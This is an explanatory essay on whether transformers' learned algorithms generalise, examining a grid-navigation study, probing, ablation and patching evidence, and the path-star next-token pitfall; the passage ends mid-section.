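# Training objectives, data statistics and whether transformers learn generalisable or brittle algorithms

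## What training objectives, data statistics and learned algorithms are

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the network's architecture, a supply of example sequences and a numerical measure of error, called the loss. An optimisation routine then adjusts the network's parameters until the loss is low. The network's procedure for turning input into output comes from this training and is not written by the engineers. Different procedures can reach the same low loss, and researchers disagree about what determines which one a network learns. This matters in practice because two networks that perform identically on familiar input can produce different outputs on new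 input.

### Two ways to follow a walk

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on text describing walks through a small square grid. Each place in the grid has an arbitrary two-letter name, and the text records a walk by giving a place, a compass direction, the next place, and so on. The names change with every walk, so memorising them doesn't help. For example, a model might read *aa NORTH bb SOUTH* and have to give the next place.

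One procedure keeps coordinates. It puts aa at (0, 0) and bb at (0, 1), subtracts one from the second number for the step south, and looks up the name stored for (0, 0), which is aa. If it has no name stored for a position, it guesses a name that has not yet come up. Another procedure relies on immediate about-turns, which are common in walks. If the last direction undoes the one before it, the procedure copies the name of the place visited just before the current one, which also gives aa here. Otherwise, it guesses a new name.

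On the walk *aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST*, only tracking coordinates gives the right answer. The coordinates are (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the step east returns to (0, 0), so the answer is aa. The about-turn rule wrongly predicts a new name because east does not undo south.

A network could reasonably learn the about-turn rule, because a walker on a four-by-four grid who chooses evenly among the available moves turns straight back one time in three on average. If the training walks never returned to a known place except by an about-turn, the rule would match the coordinate procedure on every walk, and no score computed on those walks could distinguish the two.

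### The loss, and where objective and data enter it

Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each token given the tokens before it. With a weight added for each position, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\big(-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a sequence drawn from a data distribution $D$, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability assigned by a network with parameters $\theta$. The term $-\log p$ is zero when the network assigns the correct token a probability of 1, about 0.69 when it assigns 0.5, and about 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over sequences drawn from $D$. In plain next-token prediction, all the weights $w_t$ are equal. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*,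 write the loss in this equal-weight form for a language made of brackets.

The training objective determines the weights $w_t$ and the targets, which are the tokens that count as correct. In plain next-token prediction, the target after the place *bb* is the direction the walker in the example took, even if three others were open. An engineer who wants route planning would instead make the target a step along a shortest path.

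The data enter through $D$. Data statistics are the properties of that distribution: how varied, long and hard the examples are, how they are built, and how often each pattern appears. Walks that visit every place exactly once contain no about-turns, so the about-turn rule would not help on them. Frequency also affects the order of learning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that networks trained by the usual method fit simple statistics, such as which token tends to follow which, before more intricate ones. Objective and data overlap somewhat, since doubling the weight on a kind of example has much the same effect on the loss as making it twice as common, but they are distinct enough to study experimentally.

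Loss masking means setting some of the weights $w_t$ to zero. The network still receives the masked tokens as input, and training still changes how it processes them where that helps it predict unmasked tokens, but predicting the masked tokens correctly no longer reduces the loss. If the mask covers the walk and leaves only a requested route, the network needs to retain from the walk only what the route requires. Baumgartner and colleagues masked the walk when training models on shortest paths, because a path averages four places while the walk before it contains sixteen or more.

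Engineers also usually mask the prompt in instruction tuning, the further training of a language model on pairs of prompts and good responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested this convention by training five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for prompt and response tokens, a total of 525 runs. The conventional setting (prompt 0, response 1) had the best average over five benchmarks in none of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, and a weight of 1 on both was best in one. Averaged over models and datasets, the best prompt weight was 0.17 for a benchmark of multi-step reasoning and 0.48 for one that checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

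The gain of about 6.5 per cent over the convention is an optimistic estimate, because it comes from the best of 35 settings, selected on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. Benchmark scores also don't show what procedure a model is running. Still, masking clearly affects the outcome, and the best amount seems to depend on the data.

### Why a perfect fit leaves new inputs open

Machine-learning practitioners guard against memorisation by computing the loss on new sequences from the same distribution $D$. A low test loss rules out a network that has only stored its training examples, but it does not determine which procedure the network has learned. *Rule extrapolation* is one way of checking what else a network has learned, and *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) frames the underlying problem as whether only one model minimises the test loss.

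If $D$ never produces a certain opening, no sequence that begins that way contributes to the average in the formula, so the network's behaviour after that opening can be anything without changing the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a network could still make the counts match by adding *bb*. A transformer trained on strings that follow both rules made the counts equal on 43.7 per cent of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs.

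Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term, computed on helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model, but their success on the odd prompts was very different. The extra term changed the objective and data, so these runs are not evidence about how much chance matters, but they do show that the three networks can't be distinguished by test loss. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its optimiser to favour some solutions over others. They also prove a version of the result for openings that are very rare rather than impossible, in which two models can be arbitrarily close in fit even though only one of them learns a new task from examples in its prompt.

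An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, for example a longer walk or a larger grid. A learned algorithm, or strategy, is the procedure a trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, as researchers infer it from the network's behaviour and internal workings. The algorithm is generalisable if it stays correct on inputs that differ from the training data in a stated way, and brittle if it is correct on the training distribution but fails under a stated change.

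An algorithm is generalisable or brittle only with respect to a particular change in the input. A network that stores each coordinate as one of four values might handle walks ten times longer than any in training and still fail on a five-by-five grid. It would be generalisable with respect to walk length but brittle with respect to grid size.

### How researchers infer an algorithm

The most direct method is to choose OOD inputs on which the candidate procedures give different answers, as the square walk does. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) used this method on 270 transformers trained to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Every true string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every false string failed both tests, so a network could succeed by counting or by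 checking the nesting. The test strings, such as *())(*, had equal counts but bad nesting. All 270 networks scored at least 99 per cent on strings like those in training. On the test strings, some networks answered as if they were counting and others as if they were checking the nesting, while another cluster answered according to whether the string began with an opening bracket.

That last cluster is a problem for the method. Judging strings by their first bracket would mislabel half of the false strings in the familiar data. These networks were almost always right on that data, so they cannot have been using that rule there. An OOD test shows what a network does on OOD inputs, and concluding that it does the same on ordinary ones requires further argument.

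Other methods examine a transformer's activations, the numbers it computes at every layer and position and passes to later layers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, fitted to predict some quantity such as the current coordinate on the grid. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple formula can extract. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses the information. A probe can also succeed by relying on something that only correlates with the quantity. One check is to fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

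*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of information that is present in a network but not used. Transformers were given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook method is to raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. The networks answered 99.83 per cent of questions correctly on combinations of number and base held out of training. Probes at the position of the token D recovered B to the power D almost perfectly and the quotient nearly as well (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). These results don't show that the networks had learned the textbook method, because the probes found much of the same information before any training, in some cases nearly as well as after.

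Attention patterns are also an unreliable guide to the algorithm a transformer has learned. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer's computation at one position use information from other positions. Wen and colleagues proved that in two-layer transformers that handle nested brackets correctly, a layer's attention pattern can be close to random. The transformers they trained also showed a wide range of patterns, most of them unlike the orderly one a programmer would expect.

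Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. In ablation, they remove or zero part of the computation and measure how much performance drops. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to predict closing brackets of the right type. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth, but deleting the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a link chosen at random.

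Further interventions in the same paper indicate that these directions help to compute where the attention goes, so the network probably uses depth, through a path that the deletion left intact.

Ablation is much better at showing that a part matters than that it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that networks often contain backup components that take over when another fails. Zeroing activations can also push a network into a state that never arises in normal use, which makes any damage harder to interpret. A part can also seem unimportant if it is tested only on familiar inputs. When Li and colleagues flattened all the attention patterns in their bracket classifiers, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 per cent on average, but accuracy on the OOD strings changed a great deal, falling in some networks and rising in others.

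Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input instead of deleting them. On the grid, one could run a network on two walks that differ only in the last direction, then copy the activations at that position from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to the place where the first walk's direction leads, those activations carry the direction that the network acts on. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between copying from a run with an altered input into a normal run, which tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, and copying from the normal run into the altered one, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The results can differ when either of two components can produce the right answer alone, because altering one in the normal run changes nothing, while restoring one in the altered run corrects the answer.

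Darade and Thorat used patching to settle what their probes could not. They replaced everything that the answer positions read from the position of D with the corresponding activations from another question. When the other question differed only in N, or only in B, no answer changed. When it differed only in D, 99.84 per cent of answers switched to the other question's answer. This route must therefore have carried the digit position and not a quotient, which would depend on N and B. The result covers only that route and the questions they tried. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in general does not show how a model behaves outside the set of prompts used, so a claim that an algorithm generalises also needs the OOD test.

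### Four positions on what decides the algorithm

The objective-first position is that the training objective, meaning which tokens count and which outputs count as correct, decides which procedure a transformer learns. The data-first position is that the training distribution decides this, as in the title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025). The division-of-labour view is that the objective fixes the type of strategy while data statistics govern how robust it is. This view is an interpretation of results from Baumgartner and colleagues, who do not use the phrase. The interaction position is that the effect of changing either the objective or the data depends on the other, so neither has a fixed role.

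## The grid-navigation experiment and the claim drawn from it

The division-of-labour view rests largely on one small study, *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* by Baumgartner and colleagues. It was posted on 17 November 2025 and appeared at a NeurIPS workshop. Earlier researchers had worried that next-token prediction encourages heuristics that look like planning on familiar input but fail on unfamiliar input. Baumgartner and colleagues suspected that whether this happens depends heavily on the training data. A model that has to predict an exploratory walk may need a map to keep its errors low, while a model that learns only from efficient routes to a goal may need only shortcuts.

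### Three models on a four-by-four grid

All three models in the study use the GPT-2 small architecture, a twelve-layer transformer with 124 million parameters. Each learned from a million random grids.

The Foraging model learned by plain next-token prediction on random walks of 120 steps, which is roughly how long a random walker takes to reach every place on the grid. Every place and direction in the walk therefore counted towards the loss.

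The other two models learned to find shortest paths (SP). Each of their training examples contained a walk that revealed the grid, a start and a goal, and a shortest path between the two. Loss masking excluded the walk, so only the path counted towards the loss. For SP-Hamiltonian (SP-H), the walk was Hamiltonian, visiting all sixteen places exactly once. Suppose the walk goes three steps east along the bottom row, one north, three west along the next row, and so on. If the start is the bottom-left corner and the goal is the place directly above it, the walk takes seven steps between them, and the model has to infer that a single step north is enough.

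Baumgartner and colleagues made SP-Random Walk (SP-RW) by further training the finished SP-H model on shortest-path questions with random walks of 10 to 50 steps. These walks could miss some parts of the grid and cross others repeatedly, but each contained every place that could lie on a shortest path between start and goal.

Hamiltonian walks vary much less than random ones. A four-by-four grid has only 552, counting each direction of travel separately, and all have the same length and never return to a place. Baumgartner and colleagues kept some of these shapes out of training for the tests, so SP-H can't have passed by recalling whole walks. It could still have relied on regularities that all Hamiltonian walks share.

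| | Foraging | SP-H | SP-RW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in each example | Random, 120 steps | Hamiltonian, 16 places | Random, 10–50 steps |
| What counts in the loss | The whole walk | The shortest path only | The shortest path only |
| Starting point | New network | New network | Finished SP-H model |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 20 more |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy on four-by-four grids | Next step: above 96% after 30 steps | Shortest path: 100% | Shortest path: above 97% |
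| Accuracy on five-by-five grids | Next step: 98.3% | Edge-to-edge path: 3.6% | All paths: 42.2%; edge-to-edge: 78% |
| Accuracy at other walk lengths | Next step: 100% at 2–3 steps, 71% at about 11 | 0% | No figure outside 10–50 steps |

### How well each model generalised

On five-by-five grids, 98.3 per cent of the Foraging model's next steps were correct. A step is a direction and the name of the place it leads to, and any legal direction counts because a random walk has no single right continuation. The model also completed every Hamiltonian cycle in the tests, naming the place where the tour closes after a tour of the whole grid.

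The first of these results is weaker evidence for a map than it looks. A network can predict many steps without coordinates or the about-turn rule, by finding an earlier moment when the walk left the same place in the same direction and copying the name that followed. Researchers call the attention heads (parallel units of attention within a layer) that do this kind of copying an induction circuit. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that such copying fully accounts for the performance of large language models on random walks in their prompts, and reports that ablating the heads involved substantially degrades that performance. Copying works just as well on a five-by-five grid as on a four-by-four one. It fails when the walk takes a step it has never taken before and arrives somewhere familiar, as at the end of a Hamiltonian cycle, so the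 perfect score on cycles is stronger evidence for a map than the 98.3 per cent.

The Foraging model's accuracy also depended on how much of the walk it had seen. It was perfect after two or three steps, fell to 71 per cent at around eleven, and climbed back above 96 per cent beyond thirty. To find out why, Baumgartner and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured turning straight back, using 500 walks at each length:

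$$B = z(d_{\text{rev}}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{valid}}|-1}\sum_{d' \neq d_{\text{rev}}} z(d')$$

Here $z(d)$ is the model's raw score for direction $d$ before conversion into a probability, $d_{\text{rev}}$ is the direction that undoes the last move, and the sum runs over the other legal moves in the set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{valid}}$. A positive $B$ means the model is biased towards going back. $B$ was 0.114 on the shortest walks and 0.029 at around eleven steps, and approached zero on long ones. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as the model switching from a local tendency to reverse to reasoning with a map, and they take the dip in accuracy to mark the switch.

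Both curves have more mundane explanations. A $B$ of 0.114 is a slight preference. With three equally good moves open, it raises the probability of going back from 33 to 36 per cent. Even a model with a perfect map should show some preference for going back early in a walk, because the text doesn't yet reveal how close the edges of the grid are and the way back is the only move that is sure to be legal. The preference should fade as the walk reveals the edges. The dip in accuracy may come partly from the names. No model can name a place that the walk hasn't reached, and much of the grid is still unvisited after eleven steps, whereas a model that turns back after two steps always has a name to give.

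SP-H scored perfectly on its own task and zero with walks of any other length. Baumgartner and colleagues also tested it on five-by-five grids, asking for paths between opposite edges. These paths take four steps in the same direction, which is impossible on the training grid, and SP-H got 3.6 per cent of them right. Its accuracy on the larger grid was 83 per cent when start and goal were neighbours and fell to zero by a distance of seven steps. The 83 per cent is puzzling because a Hamiltonian walk on a five-by-five grid has 25 places, a length at which SP-H should fail completely. The simplest explanation is that the walks on the larger grid covered only sixteen places.

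Further training on random walks corrected much of this. SP-RW handled walks of 10 to 50 steps and found 78 per cent of edge-to-edge paths. Over all paths, it averaged 42.2 per cent on five-by-five grids and 17.4 per cent on six-by-six ones. Many of the failures were on longer paths. On the five-by-five grid, accuracy fell from 95 per cent for neighbouring places to 22 per cent for places eight steps apart. The longest shortest path on the training grid is six steps, and SP-RW found only 28.6 per cent of paths longer than that.

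### Coordinates and direction tokens

Baumgartner and colleagues first plotted the activations using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which activations vary most. In the Foraging model's first three layers, the plots showed a noisy representation of position. By layer 7 they looked like the grid, with one axis for east–west and another for north–south. In the last two layers, places were instead grouped by the moves they allow. Each corner stood alone, places along the edges clustered by the directions they share, and the four central places merged. This grouping makes sense just before the output, since the model has to produce a legal direction after each place.

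The researchers then fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict a place's two coordinates from the activations at its name. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions account for, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. On a four-by-four grid, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.3 of a square, small enough to identify the right place most of the time. The probe's weights for the two coordinates were almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was −0.04), as one would expect if the network represents the coordinates separately.

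An untrained network gives a baseline for a probe like this, as it did in the base-conversion task. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) probed a network for map coordinates and obtained an R² of 0.53 before training and 0.99 after training on taxi routes. The low score at the Foraging model's first layer suggests that a high baseline is not a serious problem here, and that the later layers build most of what the probe detects.

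The larger gap is that Baumgartner and colleagues report the probe only for the Foraging model. Their evidence about how the SP models represent position comes from PCA plots. In SP-H, places on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline had nearly identical activations in every layer, which they take as a sign of a shortcut based on the symmetry of Hamiltonian walks. Their examples pair row 0 with row 2, which are mirror images on a three-by-three grid but not on a four-by-four one, so it is unclear which grid the plot describes. SP-RW began with a noisy grid much like the Foraging model's, kept it through the middle layers, and ended with places squeezed into columns. PCA plots of the strongest directions of variation can easily miss a coordinate system that occupies weaker ones, and a probe would have been the way to look for it.

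The direction-token ablation provides most of the evidence in the comparison. Directions are the only tokens that describe movement. In a separate test for each layer, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all earlier direction tokens to zero at that layer's input and left the place names and the final direction intact. If accuracy collapses, the network still uses information from those tokens at that layer or later; otherwise, it has already copied the information it needs into the activations of other tokens.

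They tested the Foraging model on loops like the earlier square walk from aa back to aa. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions in the early layers, then jumped to 100 per cent when they removed them at layer 8 or later. The coordinate probe also peaks at layer 8. By that layer, the place names and the final direction seem to carry a complete record of position.

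Simple out-and-back moves recovered much sooner, reaching 65 per cent at layer 1 and 100 per cent at layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend from a direction token to the place before last, as the about-turn rule requires. So the Foraging model appears to contain a quick rule for about-turns as well as a coordinate system for everything else. The evidence for that combination is stronger than that from the curve of $B$.

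In a patching experiment, Baumgartner and colleagues took the output of layer 1's attention at the final direction of one walk and inserted it at the same point in another walk that ended with a different direction. In 97.4 per cent of 1,000 trials, the model then predicted the place reached by going in the first walk's final direction from the second walk's position. In 2.2 per cent, it predicted the first walk's own answer. Layer 1 therefore mostly passes on an instruction such as "go north", whatever the current place is. Half of its twelve heads could transmit the instruction at least 60 per cent of the time with all the others switched off. It is still unknown how the layers between 1 and 8 turn a series of such instructions into coordinates.

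For the SP models, Baumgartner and colleagues removed the directions from the walk and measured how often the model still produced a correct shortest path. As the removal moved to later layers, accuracy recovered gradually in both SP-H and SP-RW, without a jump, and the two curves were similar. The researchers conclude that both models keep depending on the direction tokens through all twelve layers and compute position as they go, without ever storing it in a form independent of those tokens. They call this strategy path-dependent.

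### From these results to a division of labour

Learning from random walks made SP-RW much more robust than SP-H. It coped with walks of many lengths and succeeded on 78 per cent of edge-to-edge paths, compared with 3.6 per cent for SP-H. But it still depended on direction tokens. The Foraging model also learned from random walks, yet it no longer depended on those tokens by layer 8. Since only the Foraging model developed a self-sufficient map, random walks alone can't explain the map. The obvious remaining difference is the training objective. The Foraging model was trained to predict the next step of the walk, and SP-RW was trained to produce a shortest path. This suggests that the objective determines the type of strategy, and the data determine how widely that strategy works.

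Part of this argument comes from Baumgartner and colleagues, who write that fine-tuning adapted SP-RW's representations to less orderly walks without fundamentally changing its computation. But they don't assign strategy to the objective and robustness to the data. In their discussion, they say that exploratory, unpredictable data encourage map-like representations, which attributes the Foraging model's *type* of strategy to its data. They also describe SP-RW's improvement as a demonstration of what exploratory data can do. Their abstract places the models on a spectrum from world models "shaped by exploratory data" to heuristics for goal-directed tasks, and they call the pattern a trade-off between generalisation and optimisation that depends on the "training regime". A training regime includes both objective and data, so their conclusion is compatible with the division-of-labour view but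 doesn't imply it.

### What differs between the models

All three models minimise the loss given earlier, with different weights $w_t$ and different targets, so "objective" in the division-of-labour argument means the task and the mask. The study does not compare next-token prediction with any other kind of training.

The three models also include no pair that differs only in objective. Foraging and SP-H differ in task, mask, type of walk and length of walk. Foraging and SP-RW were both trained on random walks, but Foraging's were 120 steps long and SP-RW's were at most 50, and SP-RW had already trained on Hamiltonian walks for twelve passes through the data. SP-H and SP-RW share an objective and differ in data, but SP-RW's training started from SP-H. A design that separated objective from data would test each combination of the two, as in this table, which does so only for new networks.

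| | Hamiltonian walks | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Training scores the walk | No model | Foraging |
| Training scores only the shortest path | SP-H | No model |

The two existing models differ in both factors, so any difference between them could come from either one. SP-RW substitutes for the missing model in the bottom-right cell, and the whole inference depends on how well it does so.

SP-RW's training history is a reason for doubt. The model began with a procedure that already found shortest paths, and adjusting that procedure to new walks may be easier for the optimiser than replacing it. The learning rate was also a tenth of SP-H's, which favours small changes. However, the fine-tuning was long. Twenty passes through a million examples in batches of 128 come to about 156,000 updates, more than three times as many as in SP-H's original training. Baumgartner and colleagues also report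 that other learning rates and schedules made little difference except to the speed of training. Even so, a network can retain its first solution for a very long time if that solution can be adapted to the new data, and the retention would then reflect the order of training more than the objective.

Another difference between the models is that Foraging had to predict the random walks, while SP-RW only received them as input, with a mask removing any penalty for failing to predict the next step. This can be described as a difference in objective, since the models had similar walks but were trained to predict different things. It can also be described as a difference in data, since every SP-RW target was an efficient route to a goal, so the model never learned *from* exploratory walks. Because the data are also the targets in next-token prediction, the choice between these descriptions is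 partly a matter of wording.

The Foraging model also received more feedback than SP-H. A walk of 120 steps contains about 240 places and directions, so two passes through a million walks gave the Foraging model around 480 million scored predictions. Shortest paths are much shorter, so SP-H's twelve passes gave it fewer than 100 million. A model might need more feedback than SP-H received to learn a self-sufficient map, whichever task provides it.

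### Whether a masked walk removes the need for a map

The best theoretical support for the objective's role comes from *Latent learning*, in which Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems generally learn information only to the extent that the current task needs it. They contrast this with rats in mazes. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes, but heads straight for the food when it later becomes hungry, so it must have learned the location before it had any use for it. But a language model that has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can fail when asked who taught Aristotle, although it answers correctly when the sentence is in the prompt.

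Applied to the grid, the argument would be that training doesn't push a model to extract a map from the walk if the model never has to predict the walk. Lampinen and colleagues are mainly concerned with facts that a model stores in its parameters and needs later, whereas the SP models have the whole walk in their input when they answer, so the argument fits them only loosely. A more serious problem is that finding shortest paths does need a map, or something close to one. In the snaking walk, the model has to cancel three steps east against three steps west to work out that the goal is one step north. For a longer path, it also has to name the places in between, so it needs to know which name belongs to which position. The start and goal can be anywhere, so over many examples the path task involves every position on the grid. If models learn what their task needs, SP-H and SP-RW should have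 learned where everything is.

The SP models may well have computed position by adding up movements, and Baumgartner and colleagues themselves describe them as doing this, which is called path integration. They differ from the Foraging model in whether the network stores the result as coordinates that no longer depend on the direction tokens or keeps computing it from those tokens. That is a real difference in mechanism, but a narrower one than the difference between having a map and not having one.

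Transformers with goal-directed training have formed maps in other settings. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the shortest path through small mazes. The two models they examined most closely solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. The input listed the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, separated by semicolons, and attention heads in the first layer gathered information about each connection at the semicolon after it. Switching on the internal feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make a model route its path through that opening, which is good evidence that the model was using the map.

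This doesn't refute the division-of-labour view, because the maze task was easier in one important way. Each cell had the same name in every maze, so the model could learn the layout once, whereas on the grid the names change each time and the model has to recover positions from movements. The result does rule out the simple version of the view, in which training on shortest paths prevents a transformer from building an internal map.

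### What the ablation measures

The maze result also suggests another reading of the direction-token ablation. A semicolon carries no information about the maze when it enters the network, but after the first layer it holds part of the map. Zeroing the semicolons' activations in a later layer would presumably make the model fail because it would lose that information, not because it depends on punctuation. An SP model might similarly store the position reached by each step on that step's direction token, in which case zeroing the direction tokens in later layers would destroy the map.

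Transformers often use the tokens in their input as storage like this. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) analyses models that use experience in their input to learn how to reach a reward. In tree-shaped mazes, the evidence suggests that the models work backwards from the reward and mark the stored tokens on the route so that they can look them up later. Probing the direction tokens of SP-H and SP-RW for coordinates would show whether these models do something similar. If the probe recovered coordinates in the middle layers, the ablation curves would be better evidence of where the SP models store their map than of whether they have one.

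The tests behind the curves differ too. The Foraging model had to supply one place name at the end of a loop, and Baumgartner and colleagues drew a separate curve for each loop length. The SP models had to produce a whole path, and could get any of its several directions and names wrong. If each path depends on a sharp consolidation of position, but the layer at which this finishes varies with the path's length or the shape of the walk, the average over many paths would rise gradually even though no single path did. The Foraging results hint at this, since out-and-back moves recovered by layer 2 and longer loops at layer 8, and averaging the two would blur both jumps.

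Without any new training, one could test the SP models only on single-step paths between neighbours that the walk never joined directly, such as the bottom-left corner and the place above it in the snaking walk. The answer would be one direction and one name, which is much closer to closing a loop. Plotting a separate curve for each distance along the walk would show whether averaging produces the gradual recovery.

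Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis focuses on the Foraging model and leaves the brittleness of the SP models "behaviourally observed but not mechanistically explained". The claim that SP-RW kept the strategy of SP-H thus depends on two similar ablation curves, but two networks can both need their direction tokens and use them quite differently.

### What the accuracy scores compare

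The behavioural half of the argument, that data govern robustness, also has problems. A next step is easier to get right than a shortest path. On a five-by-five grid, a direction chosen at random is legal 80 per cent of the time, and the model then has to add one name. A path has to be legal, as short as possible and correctly named throughout. Length alone doesn't explain the gap between 98.3 per cent on next steps and 3.6 per cent on shortest paths, since a model that got each step right 98.3 per cent of the time would still complete about 93 per cent of four-step paths. But the next-step test doesn't require the model to choose a *good* move, so the two scores measure different abilities.

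*MapFormer* (2025), a study of a transformer variant for learning cognitive maps, uses a stricter score for walks. Its training loss covers every token, but its accuracy is measured only when the walk returns to a place it has already visited. This excludes places that no model could predict. Counting only returns along a new route would also exclude steps that a model can copy, which would make the Foraging result on larger grids much more informative.

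Changing the length of the walk doesn't test the models equally either. Next-token prediction on a 120-step walk trains the Foraging model at every step, so walks of any length up to 120 are familiar input. SP-H was trained only on questions about walks of exactly sixteen places, so it scored zero on lengths that were unfamiliar to it. A comparable test for the Foraging model would use a walk of several hundred steps, which the study doesn't include.

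SP-H's zero may not even reflect how it finds paths. GPT-2 marks each token's position in the text with a vector learned separately for that position. When every walk has the same length, the question always falls in the same part of the text, and the model is never trained to read questions anywhere else. Spies and colleagues found that their models with learned position vectors failed on mazes whose descriptions were longer than those in training. Only models with rotary position encoding, a scheme based on the relative distance between tokens, generalised at all. When they added a connection directly to the activations of a model with learned positions, without lengthening the text, the model used it in 35 per cent of cases, so the part that solved mazes could handle more connections than the part that read them in.

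If the same thing happened to SP-H, its path-finding procedure may have been sound, and the random walks may have helped SP-RW mostly by varying where the question appears. The data would still affect robustness, as the division-of-labour view holds, but exploration would have little to do with it. A simple test would be to train SP-H on Hamiltonian walks with a random amount of blank padding in front. The poor results on edge-to-edge paths are harder to explain this way because the shape of the grid changes, though a longer walk may also contribute.

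### The missing runs

Four further training runs would go a long way towards testing the inference, provided that every model took the same tests.

The most direct test would be to train a new network on shortest paths after random walks, with no Hamiltonian stage. This would fill the bottom-right cell of the table above. If the network still recovered gradually from the ablation, SP-RW's training history would no longer explain its gradual recovery, and the case for the objective would be much stronger. If it recovered sharply, like the Foraging model, that would mean SP-RW had inherited its strategy from SP-H and the data at the start of training had determined the type of strategy. This second outcome is quite possible, because Beckmann and colleagues found large differences in the resulting maps when they kept next-token prediction and changed the taxi routes.

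To isolate the effect of scoring the walk, two new networks could be trained on identical examples, each a random walk followed by a shortest path, with the mask removed for only one of them. The loss weight $w_t$ on the walk would then be 1 for that network and 0 for the other, with everything else equal. This is the cleanest test of the objective that the set-up allows. Intermediate weights would show whether the strategy changes abruptly or gradually. The mask was meant to keep the walk from dominating the short path in the loss, and a small weight might also do that.

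Training the Foraging model on Hamiltonian walks would fill the remaining cell, but the result would be hard to interpret. A Hamiltonian walk never returns to a place, so every name in it is new and unpredictable. The directions are partly predictable, because the walker must avoid places it has visited without cutting itself off from those it hasn't. A model could therefore learn to track position without learning to recall which name belongs where. Failure on loops would then show only that training had never rewarded recalling names. Continuing each walk for a few dozen steps after its sixteenth place would make recall necessary again while keeping the initial Hamiltonian walk.

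The fourth run reverses SP-RW's training order by fine-tuning the finished Foraging model on shortest paths with the walk masked. If the objective determines the type of strategy, path-dependence should replace the self-sufficient map, at least after long training. If the map remains, both fine-tuned models will have kept what they learned first, one through a change of data and the other through a change of objective. SP-RW's unchanged strategy would then be evidence that the effects of early training persist, and the division-of-labour view would lose its main support.

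## The case that the training objective decides

Baumgartner and colleagues never changed the objective while keeping the data fixed. Other researchers have done this on planning tasks, where a program generates the examples and the same examples can serve several objectives. It is much harder with large language models, because switching from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers, usually changes the examples too.

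### The path-star task

The argument that the training objective decides which kind of algorithm a transformer learns comes mainly from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, on some tasks, next-token training fails to produce a good predictor of the next token. Earlier critics had often complained instead that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake about 87 per cent of the time. This complaint assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor.

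Their example is the path-star task, in which several arms lead away from a central node. The input lists every connection in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to output the nodes from the centre to the goal. With the arms 7→3→9→4→1 and 7→8→2→5→6, the input might be *2 5 | 7 3 | 9 4 | 5 6 | 7 8 | 3 9 | 8 2 | 4 1 / 7 6 =*, and the answer would be *7 8 2 5 6*. The node names change with every graph, so memorising routes doesn't help.

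A person would probably start at the goal, find the connection that ends in 6, step back to 5, and continue back to 8. The only decision is whether to leave the centre for 3 or 8, because every later node has only one way onwards.

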